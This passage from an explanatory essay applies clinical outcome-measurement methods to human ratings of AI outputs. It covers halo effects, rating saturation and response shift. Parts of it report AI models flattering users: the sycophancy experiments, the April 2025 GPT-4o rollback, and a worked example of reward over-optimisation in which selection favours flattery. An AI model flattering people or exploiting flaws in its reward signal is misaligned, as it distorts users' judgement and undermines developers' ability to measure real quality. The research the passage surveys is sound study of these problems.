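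| Discriminant | Scores correlate weakly with measures of something else | A fatigue score correlates less with anxiety than with another fatigue score | Helpfulness scores don't rise when somebody pads an output with repetition |
| Known-groups | Scores differ between groups that are known to differ | People who use a wheelchair outdoors report worse mobility than people who don't | Sound advice scores higher than a copy with the wrong deadline |
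| Criterion | Scores agree with a gold standard | A short questionnaire agrees with the long one it replaces | Raters prefer the program that passes its tests |

The FDA covers convergent and known-groups evidence under its component H, and tells sponsors to consider how strongly two measures should be related before setting a cut-off for the correlation. In its example, patients report how well they get around in daily life and also take tests of walking capacity, walking speed and leg strength. A sponsor should expect only a moderate correlation between the reports and the tests because patients live in different surroundings, and someone with fairly strong legs may still struggle if they live on the fourth floor.

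Measurement error also weakens correlations:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Suppose helpfulness and the lawyer's verdict have a true correlation of 0.80, but the raters' scores have a reliability of 0.40 and the lawyer's 0.80. The developer will observe a correlation of only 0.45. It will be lower still if nearly all the outputs are good, because their quality then varies little.

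For known-groups evidence, FDA advises against forming groups by splitting a reference score into halves or thirds, because the cut-offs are arbitrary. AI developers can avoid this problem by creating the groups themselves, which clinical researchers can't do because it would mean harming patients. Developers can take a correct output that includes a deadline, make a copy with the wrong deadline, and count how often raters prefer the original.

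Criterion evidence is harder to get, because most advice has no gold standard. Whether scores appear valid can also depend on the criterion chosen. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 language models score transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons on seven aspects of teaching. They compared each model's ranking of the lessons with a ranking based on expert ratings and another based on how much more the teacher's pupils had learned than expected. Models that agreed more with the experts did not agree more with the learning gains, and in many cases their scores were more negatively related to learning. Combining the models' votes made this worse.

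The raters in that study were models, and both criteria are noisy. Some of the expert ratings came from the 63 specialists whose scores had low reliability in Hardy's earlier work. Noise can explain weak correlations but doesn't readily explain negative ones. A developer who shows that raters agree with experts therefore still needs to show that the experts' standard is related to what happens to users.

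### One impression or several qualities

Many datasets include scores on several attributes, which should make convergent and discriminant evidence easy to collect. But because of the halo effect, a rater's scores on five attributes can all reflect one general impression.

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports correlations between helpfulness and four other attributes for two NVIDIA datasets. Raters scored each attribute on a five-point scale. The last column gives the agreement between raters after the team excluded about half of all annotations.

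| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 | Agreement between raters, HelpSteer2 (weighted kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.55 |

In HelpSteer2, correctness and helpfulness share 89% of their variance (r = 0.94), so collecting both scores adds very little to collecting one. Wang and colleagues suggest that factual accuracy decides which output is more helpful once nearly all outputs are coherent. That is plausible and fits the lower correlation between coherence and helpfulness, since coherence scores averaged 3.64 out of 4.

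However, a correlation of 0.94 is suspiciously high. If the errors in two scores are independent, the correlation can't exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities, even when both scores measure the same quality. Agreement on helpfulness was also 0.79, so the limit is about 0.79 for one rater's scores and about 0.92 for averages of three raters. The observed correlation exceeds both limits, so errors in one score tended to come with errors in the other. A halo effect would produce this pattern, and so would a false belief, since a rater who misremembers the benefit deadline will mark a correct output down on both attributes.

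The low correlations for complexity and verbosity show that raters didn't give every attribute the same score. But these two attributes are more descriptive than evaluative, so a rater's good overall impression of an output is less likely to affect their scores.

An experiment can detect a halo more directly. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) showed crowdworkers some outputs that a model had written for a different prompt. These outputs were irrelevant to the request, but their facts were no worse than usual, and the workers had instructions to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request. They still marked the mismatched outputs as less factual and more self-contradictory, apparently because they had already decided that the outputs were bad.

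A developer could apply the same method to the job-loss advice by making one quality worse at a time. If raters give a lower accuracy score when only the warmth has changed, the accuracy score partly measures warmth.

### What PRISM's raters rewarded

Chen and colleagues examined which qualities a single overall rating reflects. They analysed 29,347 outputs from 21 models, rated by 1,396 people in the PRISM dataset. Before chatting with the models, these people had said how important seven attributes were to them: reflecting their values, creativity, fluency, factuality, diversity of viewpoints, safety and helpfulness. The analysis compares outputs for the same prompt, so differences between prompts or between strict and lenient raters can't explain the results.

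The researchers measured 12 features of each text. Seven were meant to stand for the attributes in the survey. The other five weren't in the survey: length, lists and headings, positive sentiment, praise for the user, and wording typical of refusals or AI disclaimers. The table shows how ratings changed when a feature rose by one standard deviation and the others stayed the same.

| Feature | Asked about in the survey? | Change in rating (1–100 scale) |
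|---|---|---|
| Length | No | +5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | Yes, as helpfulness | +3.69 |
| Lists and headings | No | +1.93 |
| Coherence | Yes, as fluency | +1.58 |
| Caution markers | Yes, as safety | +0.05 |
| Refusal or disclaimer wording | No | −2.14 |

The five features that the survey left out explained at least as much of the variation in ratings as the seven it covered. This would be a failure of discriminant evidence if the longer outputs were no better than the shorter ones. The median output in PRISM had only 57 words, so longer ones probably contained more information and not just padding. At least 24% of people asked for longer or more detailed answers at some point, compared with 7% who asked for shorter ones. Both figures are probably too low, because the rules for finding such requests missed most of them.

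The small correlation (0.08) between length and helpfulness in HelpSteer2 doesn't settle the matter either, because it compares outputs to different prompts, and a long output to one request may be less complete than a short output to another.

#### Three ways to represent an attribute

If ratings reflect the qualities people say they value, people who care more about factuality should reward it more in their ratings. When Chen and colleagues tested this, the result depended heavily on which measure of factuality they used.

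| Representation | How it works | Example for factuality | Link between priorities and ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text proxy | One feature that a program can count | Numbers and capitalised words per 100 words | 0.00 |
| Lens composite | All 12 features, weighted by how well they predict people's impressions of the attribute | A weighted mix that includes length | 0.33 |
| Model profile | Other people's average impression of the model that wrote the output | How factual others found that model | 0.85 |

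A positive figure in the last column means people who gave an attribute higher priority also rewarded it more. The text proxy and the model profile differed statistically significantly from each other, but the lens composite didn't differ significantly from either.

The profile result could be a halo effect on a larger scale. Across the 21 models, the seven profiles had an average correlation of 0.92. If every pair were correlated that strongly, a single dimension would account for (1 + 6 × 0.92) / 7 = 93% of the variation between models. The researchers therefore removed each model's overall perceived quality, and the link between priorities and profiles fell to 0.29 but remained significant. It disappeared, averaging −0.06, when they paired each priority with the profile for a different attribute. People's ratings therefore contain some information about the particular qualities they name,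 but much more about a shared overall impression.

Those impressions may still be mistaken. People perceived longer outputs as more factual and outputs with lists as more helpful, but nobody checked the facts independently, so PRISM can't show whether length made outputs more informative or only made them look that way. A count of numbers and capitalised words is a crude measure of factuality, so the zero in the first row may reflect poor measurement more than a lack of self-knowledge.

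#### How much personal information helped

The team also tried to predict which of two outputs a person would rate higher. A simple model trained on everyone's ratings was right for 65.8% of pairs. Adding comments the person had written about their other conversations improved this by 0.13 percentage points (95% interval 0.02 to 0.24), the largest gain from any personal information. The priorities people had stated in the survey brought no detectable improvement, and demographic information made the predictions worse. A more flexible general model improved on the simple one by 1.11 points.

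In 1,000 pairs, adding personal information gives about one more correct prediction, while using the better general model gives about 11 more. People's preferences still differ, since those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations rewarded length less. For this dataset, a developer would do better to improve the general model first, and to ask people directly what length they prefer instead of inferring it from their broad priorities.

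The data come from 2023, when the models' outputs were short. People who now receive several pages from an assistant may reward length much less.

### Confidence and agreement

Hosking and colleagues also tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. They instructed several 2023 models to write either authoritatively or cautiously. Separate groups of crowdworkers then rated the outputs' quality, marked their errors, and judged how assertive they were. The researchers checked a subset of the outputs for errors themselves.

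Crowdworkers missed some of the factual errors that the researchers found, and missed more when the output was assertive. They reported more factual errors in cautious outputs than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer, partly because cautious outputs were shorter and made fewer claims.

Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality scores. Confidence could have raised the scores, or better outputs could have come across as more confident. The comparison with the researchers' own checks is stronger evidence of a bias, although the researchers knew what they were looking for. Current models make different mistakes, but a developer can easily repeat the test by writing the same wrong deadline once in a confident tone and once in a hesitant one.

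Sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with or flatter users too much, is a more serious problem because researchers have measured an effect on the person as well as on the rating. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first compared 11 models with people and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. On Reddit posts whose writers the forum's community had judged to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

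The team then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from the forum, again on the side the community had judged wrong. They read a response that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. The first experiment also varied how warm and human the tone was, and the second varied whether participants thought a person or an AI had written the text. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or non-sycophantic model for eight turns.

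| Effect of sycophantic advice (points on 1–7 scales) | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, stated author varied (801 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the output | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Willingness to use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

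Participants gave higher scores to sycophantic advice, which made them less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. They also wrote to the other person in the dispute, and 75% of those who had received critical advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic advice. Neither a neutral tone nor a label saying that an AI had written the advice significantly reduced its effect on participants' judgements. A reward model trained on these scores would learn to favour sycophantic advice.

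Whether the ratings were wrong depends on whether the participants should have apologised. In the imagined disputes, that judgement comes from the Reddit community. In the real conflicts, nobody heard the other side, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The experiments also had no neutral condition, so part of the gap may exist because criticism made people more willing to apologise. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral outputs but found that people often took them as approval. Even so, the results show that a response's rating can rise while its effect on the rater's life gets worse.

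### An update that users liked

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company finished the rollout on Friday 25 April, recognized the problem by Sunday, and changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

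In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and paid too little attention to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. In its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It called this an early assessment and published no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs signal contributed to the problem.

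In OpenAI's testing before release, the automated evaluations looked good, and so did a trial with a small number of users, which tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between outputs and usage. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they hadn't been told to look for sycophancy. OpenAI released the model despite the testers' concerns because users liked it, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

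The user trial was a poor check on this training signal because both relied partly on the same kind of answer, so a model that flattered people could do well in each. The testers' misgivings were a different kind of evidence. They were vague and hard to quantify, but a clinical researcher who found two measures of the same quality in conflict would want to know why before relying on either. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases because of such qualitative evidence, even when user trials look good.

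### When training raises the score

When a clinical trial uses a fatigue score to compare patients, nobody redesigns the drug after each answer to raise the score. Companies do select drugs partly on such scores, but from a small number of candidates. RLHF, by contrast, repeatedly changes a model to produce higher-scoring outputs, and it can search a vast range of possible outputs.

This difference from medicine matters most, because a score can be almost perfectly valid for ordinary outputs and fail for the ones that training selects. Suppose that true quality is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, and that the reward model's score equals it in 999 of every 1,000 outputs. The remaining output is pure flattery, with a quality of 1 and a score of 6. Score and quality then have a correlation of 0.99 across all outputs. If a developer generates several outputs for each prompt and keeps the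 one with the highest score, the developer will keep the flattery whenever it appears.

| Outputs to choose from | Average score of the winner | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 4.9 | 4.8 |
| 100 | 5.1 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 5.6 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 6.0 | 1.0 |

As optimisation continues, the score keeps rising, while quality rises at first, then stalls and collapses. The reward model would still score very well in a validity study of a few hundred ordinary outputs, because the sample would probably include no flattery. The example assumes that the highest-scoring output is a bad one, which need not be true, but optimisation exploits flaws of exactly this kind.

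Researchers call this reward over-optimisation. The main early experiment is by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), who used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models on its choices. As Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, summarise it, the gold score first rose with the square root of the distance between the trained model and its starting point, then fell. The distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of different outputs have changed. For choosing the best of N outputs, researchers use

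K = ln N − (N − 1)/N

which gives 0.64 for the best of 4 and 8.0 for the best of 8,192.

Aouad and colleagues asked how much more feedback would help. In a simplified model where the quality of outputs follows a normal distribution, they proved that

gain in quality ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of quality, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the chance that a given output is relevant to a prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once K exceeds the logarithm of the data, searching harder can't raise the limit and risks exploiting mistakes in the reward model.

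They tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score each reward model could reach grew roughly with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. That quantity rises by only 40% from the smallest dataset to the largest, which is 500 times as large. For some of the models, growth with ln M fitted about equally well, so the experiment supports the claim that gains are slow more strongly than the claim that they follow one exact curve.

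Collecting more feedback is therefore an expensive way to make heavy optimisation safe, and it addresses only part of the problem. These experiments treat the gold model's judgement as correct by definition, so they measure the gap between the reward model and the source of its labels. With human feedback, there is also a gap between what raters choose and what people need. If raters reward flattery, more comparisons would only train the reward model to match that preference more accurately.

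Other training methods have the same weakness. Direct preference optimisation trains a model on people's choices without a separate reward model, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports a similar decline in quality when training moves the model too far from its starting point, sometimes before the first pass through the data is finished. Retraining a reward model on fresh feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less.

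In FDA's terms, training changes the context of use. Evidence that raters recognised good advice from last year's model supports using their scores on similar outputs, but it doesn't necessarily support using them on a new model trained to get high scores from them. The developer has to repeat the comparisons on the new model's outputs, especially the highest-scoring ones.

### Whether ratings are the best measure available

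Developers can reply that the alternatives to ratings are worse. Outcomes take months to appear, depend on much besides the advice, and are expensive to collect. If a better output raised the share of people who claim unemployment benefit on time from 80% to 84%, a trial would need about 1,440 people for each of the two versions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A developer can collect thousands of ratings in a day. People also disagree about which outcomes count, since one user may want the first job they can get while another would rather wait for a better one.

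Asking for an external outcome would be a mistake for some constructs, such as whether an output comforted the person who asked or how nauseated a patient feels. The FDA sees little uncertainty about whether a patient's rating of nausea reflects the patient's experience.

The reply is weaker when raters are judging something they can't observe, such as whether advice is correct or how it will affect a friendship. Ratings may still be the most practical training signal there, but calling them the best proxy requires evidence that they track the outcome. Planted errors can test raters within days, and a lawyer can check a sample of the highest-scoring outputs, so gathering that evidence doesn't require following every user for a year. In the GPT-4o episode, people who had simply spent time talking to the model gave a more accurate warning before release.

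After the episode, OpenAI said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help with advice whose faults become obvious later, such as when it causes a user to miss a deadline. It will help less with someone who never apologised to a friend, lost touch with them, and still believes the chatbot was right.

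## Responsiveness: whether feedback detects real change

A measure of long-term satisfaction is useful to a developer only if it changes when the advice gets better or worse. COSMIN calls this property responsiveness. *The COSMIN checklist for evaluating the methodological quality of studies* treats it as the validity of a change score, the difference between two scores. A responsive instrument's score changes when the construct changes, and by about the right amount.

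Detecting any difference at all is much easier than detecting real change. *Breaking the Illusion of Review Reliability under Static Evaluation* (2026) tested reworded abstracts of scientific papers. In 88.9% of their answers, readers agreed that the core research content was the same, yet language models acting as reviewers gave the reworded abstracts higher scores. Those scores were sensitive to wording, but they weren't responsive as measures of the research. They might be defensible as measures of writing, since the readers found the new abstracts at least as suitable for a formal paper as the originals.

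Clinical researchers have often judged responsiveness by effect size, the average change divided by the spread of starting scores. Angst (2011) defends the practice in *The new COSMIN guidelines confront traditional concepts of responsiveness*. He argues that if two questionnaires follow the same patients through the same treatment, any difference between their effect sizes must come from the questionnaires. Four COSMIN researchers replied in the same article with an example in which a treatment is expected to have a moderate effect and three instruments show effect sizes of 0.80, 0.40 and 0.15. The second fits best, because the first may be registering change in people who haven't changed.

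Angst also objects that the 75% pass mark is arbitrary because researchers choose how many hypotheses to test, and the reply concedes that the number is arbitrary. Even so, COSMIN's approach suits AI feedback better, because flattery can raise ratings without improving the advice. Prinsen and colleagues suggest, as default hypotheses, that changes in a score should correlate at least 0.50 with changes in a measure of something similar and less than 0.30 with changes in a measure of something unrelated.

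### The smallest change that matters to patients

The minimal important change (MIC) refers to change within one person. Each patient has their own threshold for the smallest change that matters, and *Minimal important change (MIC)* (Terwee, Peipert and colleagues, 2021) treats the MIC as the average of these thresholds.

To estimate the minimal important change, researchers give patients the questionnaire before and after a period in which some of them should improve. Patients then answer a transition question about whether they feel better. Lundquist, Øiestad and colleagues (2025) used this method in *Minimal important change of the knee injury and osteoarthritis outcome score*, with 131 people who had mild to moderate knee osteoarthritis. After four months they asked, "How are your knee complaints now compared to the previous assessment?", with seven options from "completely recovered"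 to "worse than ever". They then looked for the change in pain score that was equally likely among improved and unimproved patients, and adjusted it for the small number who had improved.

| Who counts as importantly improved | Patients | MIC for pain, out of 100 points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| "Much better" or "completely recovered" | 25 | 11.3 (8.2 to 14.3) |
| Also "a little bit better" | 73 | 5.2 (2.8 to 7.6) |

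Lundquist and colleagues prefer the first figure because a slight improvement may not matter clinically. Terwee and colleagues recommend counting "a little better" as improved, which makes 5.2 closer to their definition of a minimal change. Pain scores differed little between patients who felt "much better", who gained 11.6 points on average, and those who felt "a little bit better", who gained 10.9. One reason may be that the transition question asked about knee complaints in general and not about pain.

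The threshold for an important change also depends on who is asked. *Minimal changes in health status questionnaires* warns that clinicians and patients may disagree about which changes are important, and developers and users could easily disagree too.

### What can change when people judge AI

For AI feedback, "change" can refer to the model, to a single output or to the user's life.

| What changes | How the developer knows | What the scores should do |
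|---|---|---|
| A new model version replaces an old one | A lawyer finds fewer errors in its advice | Rise |
| Someone damages an output on purpose | They made the edit themselves | Fall, and fall further with more damage |
| A user's situation improves over several weeks | The user files a benefit claim and reports feeling more secure | Follow the user's own account |

Only the last row describes change within a person, as the MIC does. That change is also the hardest to attribute to the assistant, since the person who lost their job may feel better because a friend found them a new one. To tell whether the assistant contributed, the developer would need a comparison group that used a different version of it.

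An average score can hide changes between model versions. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) compares successive versions on benchmark questions using the reliable change index, a clinical statistic that compares a change with its measurement error. For a pair of Llama models, performance changed reliably on 426 of 952 questions, in both directions. Of the questions the old version almost always got wrong, 163 improved and none deteriorated. Of those it almost always got right, 105 deteriorated and none improved. This asymmetry is partly due to the limits of the scale, since scores near the bottom have little room to fall and scores near the top have little room to rise, but users who relied on correct answers to those 105 questions would still notice the decline.

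Raters' expectations of a new version may also raise its scores. The FDA warns of this expectation bias in patients who know they are getting the experimental treatment, and recommends double-masked trials. The equivalent for AI is to hide from raters which model wrote each output.

### Altering outputs by a known amount

The clearest test of responsiveness is to damage outputs in steps and predict the order of the scores beforehand. A developer could take sound advice on losing a job and plant one, two or four errors in it. Another copy would contain no errors but add some praise for the user, which shouldn't affect a score for accuracy. Each rater should see only one version, since two side by side would reveal the edit. These invented results show how two sets of accuracy ratings might compare:

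| Version | First set of ratings | Second set of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| No errors, praise added | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| One error | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Two errors | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| Four errors | 2.2 | 4.2 |

The first set is responsive. The second rises by 0.4 for praise and falls by only 0.2 for four errors. With enough raters, even that small fall would be statistically significant. Order alone is weak evidence, because four versions would land in the predicted order by chance one time in 24. An expert should also grade the errors by severity, since one wrong deadline can do more harm than four misspelled names.

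No published study appears to have run this whole test on people who rate an assistant's outputs, but two come close. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested models instructed to use people's personal details conservatively, ordinarily or aggressively. Participants preferred the personalised output to one written without those details in 43.3%, 38.7% and 34.6% of comparisons respectively. The preference fell steadily, but nobody knew in advance that more personalisation was worse, so the result reflects people's tastes and doesn't test their judgement. The trend is also uncertain. If the 821 judgements were split evenly between the three instructions, the drop from conservative to aggressive is only about two standard errors, even before allowing for several answers from each person.

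*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes finer control over the alteration. The researchers adjusted a model's internal activity by set multiples to make it seek or avoid a relationship with the user, and plotted people's preferences against the size of the adjustment over 20 daily sessions. That size is known exactly, but here too a larger adjustment isn't known to lower quality.

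Researchers have applied the test more directly to automated judges. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) uses answers at five levels of factual correctness, from A0 to A4. People compared the automatically corrupted answers with expert-written ones for the same level, without knowing which was which, and chose the better match. A developer could show raters a similar set of graded answers. This would be useful because scores can rise when quality falls. In *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (2026), ROUGE-L, an automated metric that measures overlapping words, scored degraded text 0.24 standard deviations higher than undegraded text on one dataset.

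### When scores run out of room

A floor or ceiling effect occurs when many scores are at the bottom or top of a scale, so the scale can't measure further change in that direction. A patient who already has the lowest possible mobility score can get worse without the score falling. Similarly, the high coherence scores in NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 data leave little room for a more coherent model to score higher.

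Raters can also reach a ceiling, where they can't tell which output is better even though the scale has room for higher scores. If two outputs about severance pay both look expert and only a lawyer could spot the mistake in one, ordinary raters will split about evenly between them. Adding points to the scale won't fix this, but using expert raters or harder prompts might.

Such saturation is well documented for automated judges. *Preserving What Matters* (2026) found that the scores language models gave to summaries were so close together that they no longer helped to choose the best model. The evidence from human raters is thinner. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), 150 people each talked with one of three models and rated it on seven measures. All the averages were above the midpoint, and none differed significantly between models. The largest gap was 0.70 points, but the study was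 only large enough to detect gaps of 0.73 or more. The raters may have found the models equally good, or there may have been too few raters to detect a difference.

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026) tested directly for equivalence, which requires deciding beforehand how small a difference must be to count as negligible. Forty-seven people rated ten models' answers to 62 questions on a scale of 1 to 5 for how faithfully each matched an expert-approved reference answer. Two models averaged 3.0 to 3.1. The other eight averaged 1.8 to 1.9, and every pair among them differed by less than the preset margin, equal to 0.2 points on this scale.

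The researchers call this cluster a ceiling because they report deviation from the reference, and that deviation was high. The cluster is closer to a floor on the raters' own scale. A good output that took a different approach from the reference would also score low, so the eight models could differ in quality without differing on this measure.

Comparisons also have a ceiling when the opponent is weak. Suppose two new models beat an old one in 98% and 99% of comparisons. They look almost identical, but under the Bradley-Terry model the second would beat the first 67% of the time. Detecting this difference takes about 2,300 comparisons per new model against the old one, but only about 70 if the new models are compared directly.

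### How many comparisons a small improvement needs

If a new model wins a share p of comparisons against the old one, and δ = p − 0.5, the number of comparisons needed is approximately

n = (z₁ + z₂)² / (4δ²)

For a two-sided test at the 5% level, z₁ is 1.96, and for an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power), z₂ is 0.84. At a win rate of 52%, n is 7.85 / (4 × 0.02²), or about 4,900, and halving the margin above 50% quadruples n.

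Rater error makes the margin look smaller. With the 20% error rate estimated earlier from repeated answers, the observed win rate is

0.52 × 0.8 + 0.48 × 0.2 = 0.512

The margin shrinks from 2 points to 1.2, and the number of comparisons rises to about 13,600.

| True win rate | Comparisons needed without error | With a 20% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 550 |
| 55% | 800 | 2,200 |
| 52% | 4,900 | 13,600 |
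| 51% | 19,600 | 54,500 |

An observed win rate already includes the raters' errors, so estimating the true rate means working backward from it. An observed 52% would imply a true rate of about 53.3%.

These figures hold only if every comparison has a winner and all answers are independent. If 30% of comparisons end in ties and the developer discards them, 4,900 usable answers require 7,000 comparisons. If each rater makes 100 comparisons and answers from the same rater have a correlation of just 0.02, the required number roughly triples.

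*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) examined 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive judgements each on Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare two models' outputs. Most pairs were easy to separate. Six had win rates between 40% and 60%, and these typically needed about 500 judgements for 90% power. Lee points out that well-sampled pairs tend to have a clear winner, so close contests may be more common elsewhere.

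Lee also suggests using curated prompts when the budget is small, because they should produce larger margins. The evidence is mixed. Results varied less between prompts on the curated benchmark, but its median margin was 28.5 points, slightly below the Arena's 32.1.

Lee's warning about inconclusive results is better supported. A developer who collects 500 comparisons and finds no significant difference hasn't shown that the models are equal, because a study of that size would usually fail to detect a true win rate of 52%. Lee recommends estimating the margin from a pilot of 30 to 100 judgements. But a pilot of 50 that finds a 56% win rate is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 42% to 70%. That range is too wide for planning, and starting from the smallest improvement worth detecting is safer.

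### Would a user care about 52%?

The win rate can't answer this, because very different improvements produce the same figure:

- The new model is slightly more pleasant to read on every prompt, and people barely notice.
- The models are equally good on 96% of prompts, and the new one always wins on the other 4%, where the old one gets the benefit deadline wrong: 0.96 × 0.5 + 0.04 × 1 = 0.52.
- The new style delights 52% of users and annoys the other 48%.

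The second improvement could save someone a month's income, and the third could drive away nearly half the users. Graded preferences and reporting results by type of prompt would both help to tell these cases apart.

Nobody appears to have published a minimal important difference for an AI assistant's outputs, but researchers in neighbouring fields have tried to set thresholds. *Is a Mean Difference of 0.46 Relevant?* (2023) estimates that users notice a difference in websites' visual appeal when average ratings differ by at least 0.46 on a seven-point scale, but cautions that the true threshold may be lower. *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (2024) relates the gap between two translation systems' automated scores to how reliably people prefer the higher-scoring system. That relationship stays stable as the test set grows, whereas almost any gap becomes statistically significant with enough text.

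Both thresholds concern what people can perceive, but people can notice a difference without caring about it. Clinical researchers can measure importance without a long study by having patients read descriptions of two states of health and say whether moving from one to the other would be an important change. Similarly, a developer could show users pairs of outputs with known gaps in their ratings and ask whether it would matter to them which one they got. The gap at which half of them say yes would be a reasonable first threshold, though it might be much smaller for legal advice than for a poem.

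### When the rater's standard moves

Comparing scores over time assumes that a rating of 4 still means what it used to. When this assumption fails, clinical researchers call it "response shift". *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* traces the working definition to Sprangers and Schwartz, who in 1999 described a change in the meaning of a person's self-evaluation and divided it into three types.

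| Type | What changes | In a patient | In a rater of AI outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalibration | The internal standard | After severe pain, "moderate" covers pain that used to be "severe" | An output that earned a 4 two years ago now earns a 3 |
| Reprioritisation | The importance of each part | Family life comes to matter more than physical strength | Once most outputs are accurate, tone decides the score |
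| Reconceptualisation | The meaning of the construct | "Health" comes to include peace of mind | "Helpful" used to mean explaining the claim form and now means filling it in |

*Response shifting*, a synthesis of 14 qualitative studies, links recalibration to patients' comparisons with their own past health or with people in poorer health. Raters who use better models every month have a similar reason to change their standards. Having raters compare outputs directly protects against recalibration, as it does against differences in how severe raters are, but not against reprioritization or reconceptualization, which can change which output a rater prefers.

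The nearest evidence comes from speech research. *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech* (2023) reports that the same recordings of some synthetic voices scored lower when listeners heard them only alongside other high-quality voices. The lowest-ranked voices in each test lost the most. This shows that an output's score depends on the other outputs rated with it, but not whether individual listeners' standards change over the years.

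Raters' standards can also drift within a session. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment*, asked people to say whether dots were blue or purple. When blue dots became rare, people began to call dots blue that they had previously called purple. The same happened when threatening faces or unethical research proposals became rare. By analogy, raters who see fewer harmful outputs may begin to flag milder ones, so the reported rate of harm would fall more slowly than the true rate.

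A developer can detect such drift by placing a few fixed outputs early in the session for half the raters and late for the other half. If the late scores are lower, the raters have become stricter. If the late scores are only more scattered, fatigue is a more likely explanation.

### Scoring the old outputs again

Clinical researchers look for response shift with a "then-test", in which patients re-rate their earlier health by their current standards. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* traces the test to education research by Howard and colleagues in 1979. After a course meant to reduce dogmatism, participants rated themselves as more dogmatic than before, but said in interviews that the course had helped. Howard's team suspected that the participants had become stricter judges of themselves, and proposed comparing their final ratings with new ratings of how they had been at the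 start.

Patients have to remember how they felt. AI raters don't, because the old outputs still exist and can go back into the pool unchanged. Suppose the scores look like this:

| | Old model's outputs | New model's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Scored last year | 4.0 | – |
| Scored this year | 3.4 | 4.0 |

Each model scored 4.0 in its own year, so there seems to have been no progress. Scoring the old outputs again splits the apparent change into two parts:

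apparent change = (new outputs now − old outputs now) + (old outputs now − old outputs then)

0 = 0.6 + (−0.6)

By this year's standard, the new model is 0.6 points better than the old one, and the raters have become 0.6 points stricter. If the old outputs had scored 4.0 again, the developer could have concluded that neither the model nor the raters had changed much.

The same people should do the scoring both times, or the developer will mistake a new group's harsher scoring for a shift. The developer should also mix the old outputs in with new ones, without labels, and check that the facts in them are still correct. If the rules on unemployment benefit have changed since last year, for example, the old advice really has become worse.

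The order of the old outputs matters as well as their average. Cooper and Yamagishi (2021), in *How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?*, played voices from many past competitions in one new listening test. The new results correlated strongly with the original ones, so listeners still ranked the voices in much the same way. But a correlation can't reveal recalibration, because it doesn't change if every score drops by a point. A developer who finds lower scores in the same order can subtract the shift. If the consoling advice used to beat the list of actions and now loses to it by more than noise can explain, the raters want something different, and no single correction will make the two years' scores comparable.

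## What a validated feedback instrument would contain

Scoring old outputs again is informative only if the instrument's questions, labels and instructions have stayed the same. Medicine already has a fixed instrument for a narrow kind of AI output. Doctors use the nine-item Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument (PDSQI-9) to judge AI summaries of patients' records.

### Building and testing the PDSQI-9

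*Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) describes how nine people chose the items over three rounds of discussion. Three were physicians, and the rest worked in software, data science, quality improvement and computational linguistics. They started from an established form for rating doctors' notes, dropped two of its items, and added one on citations and one on stigmatising language.

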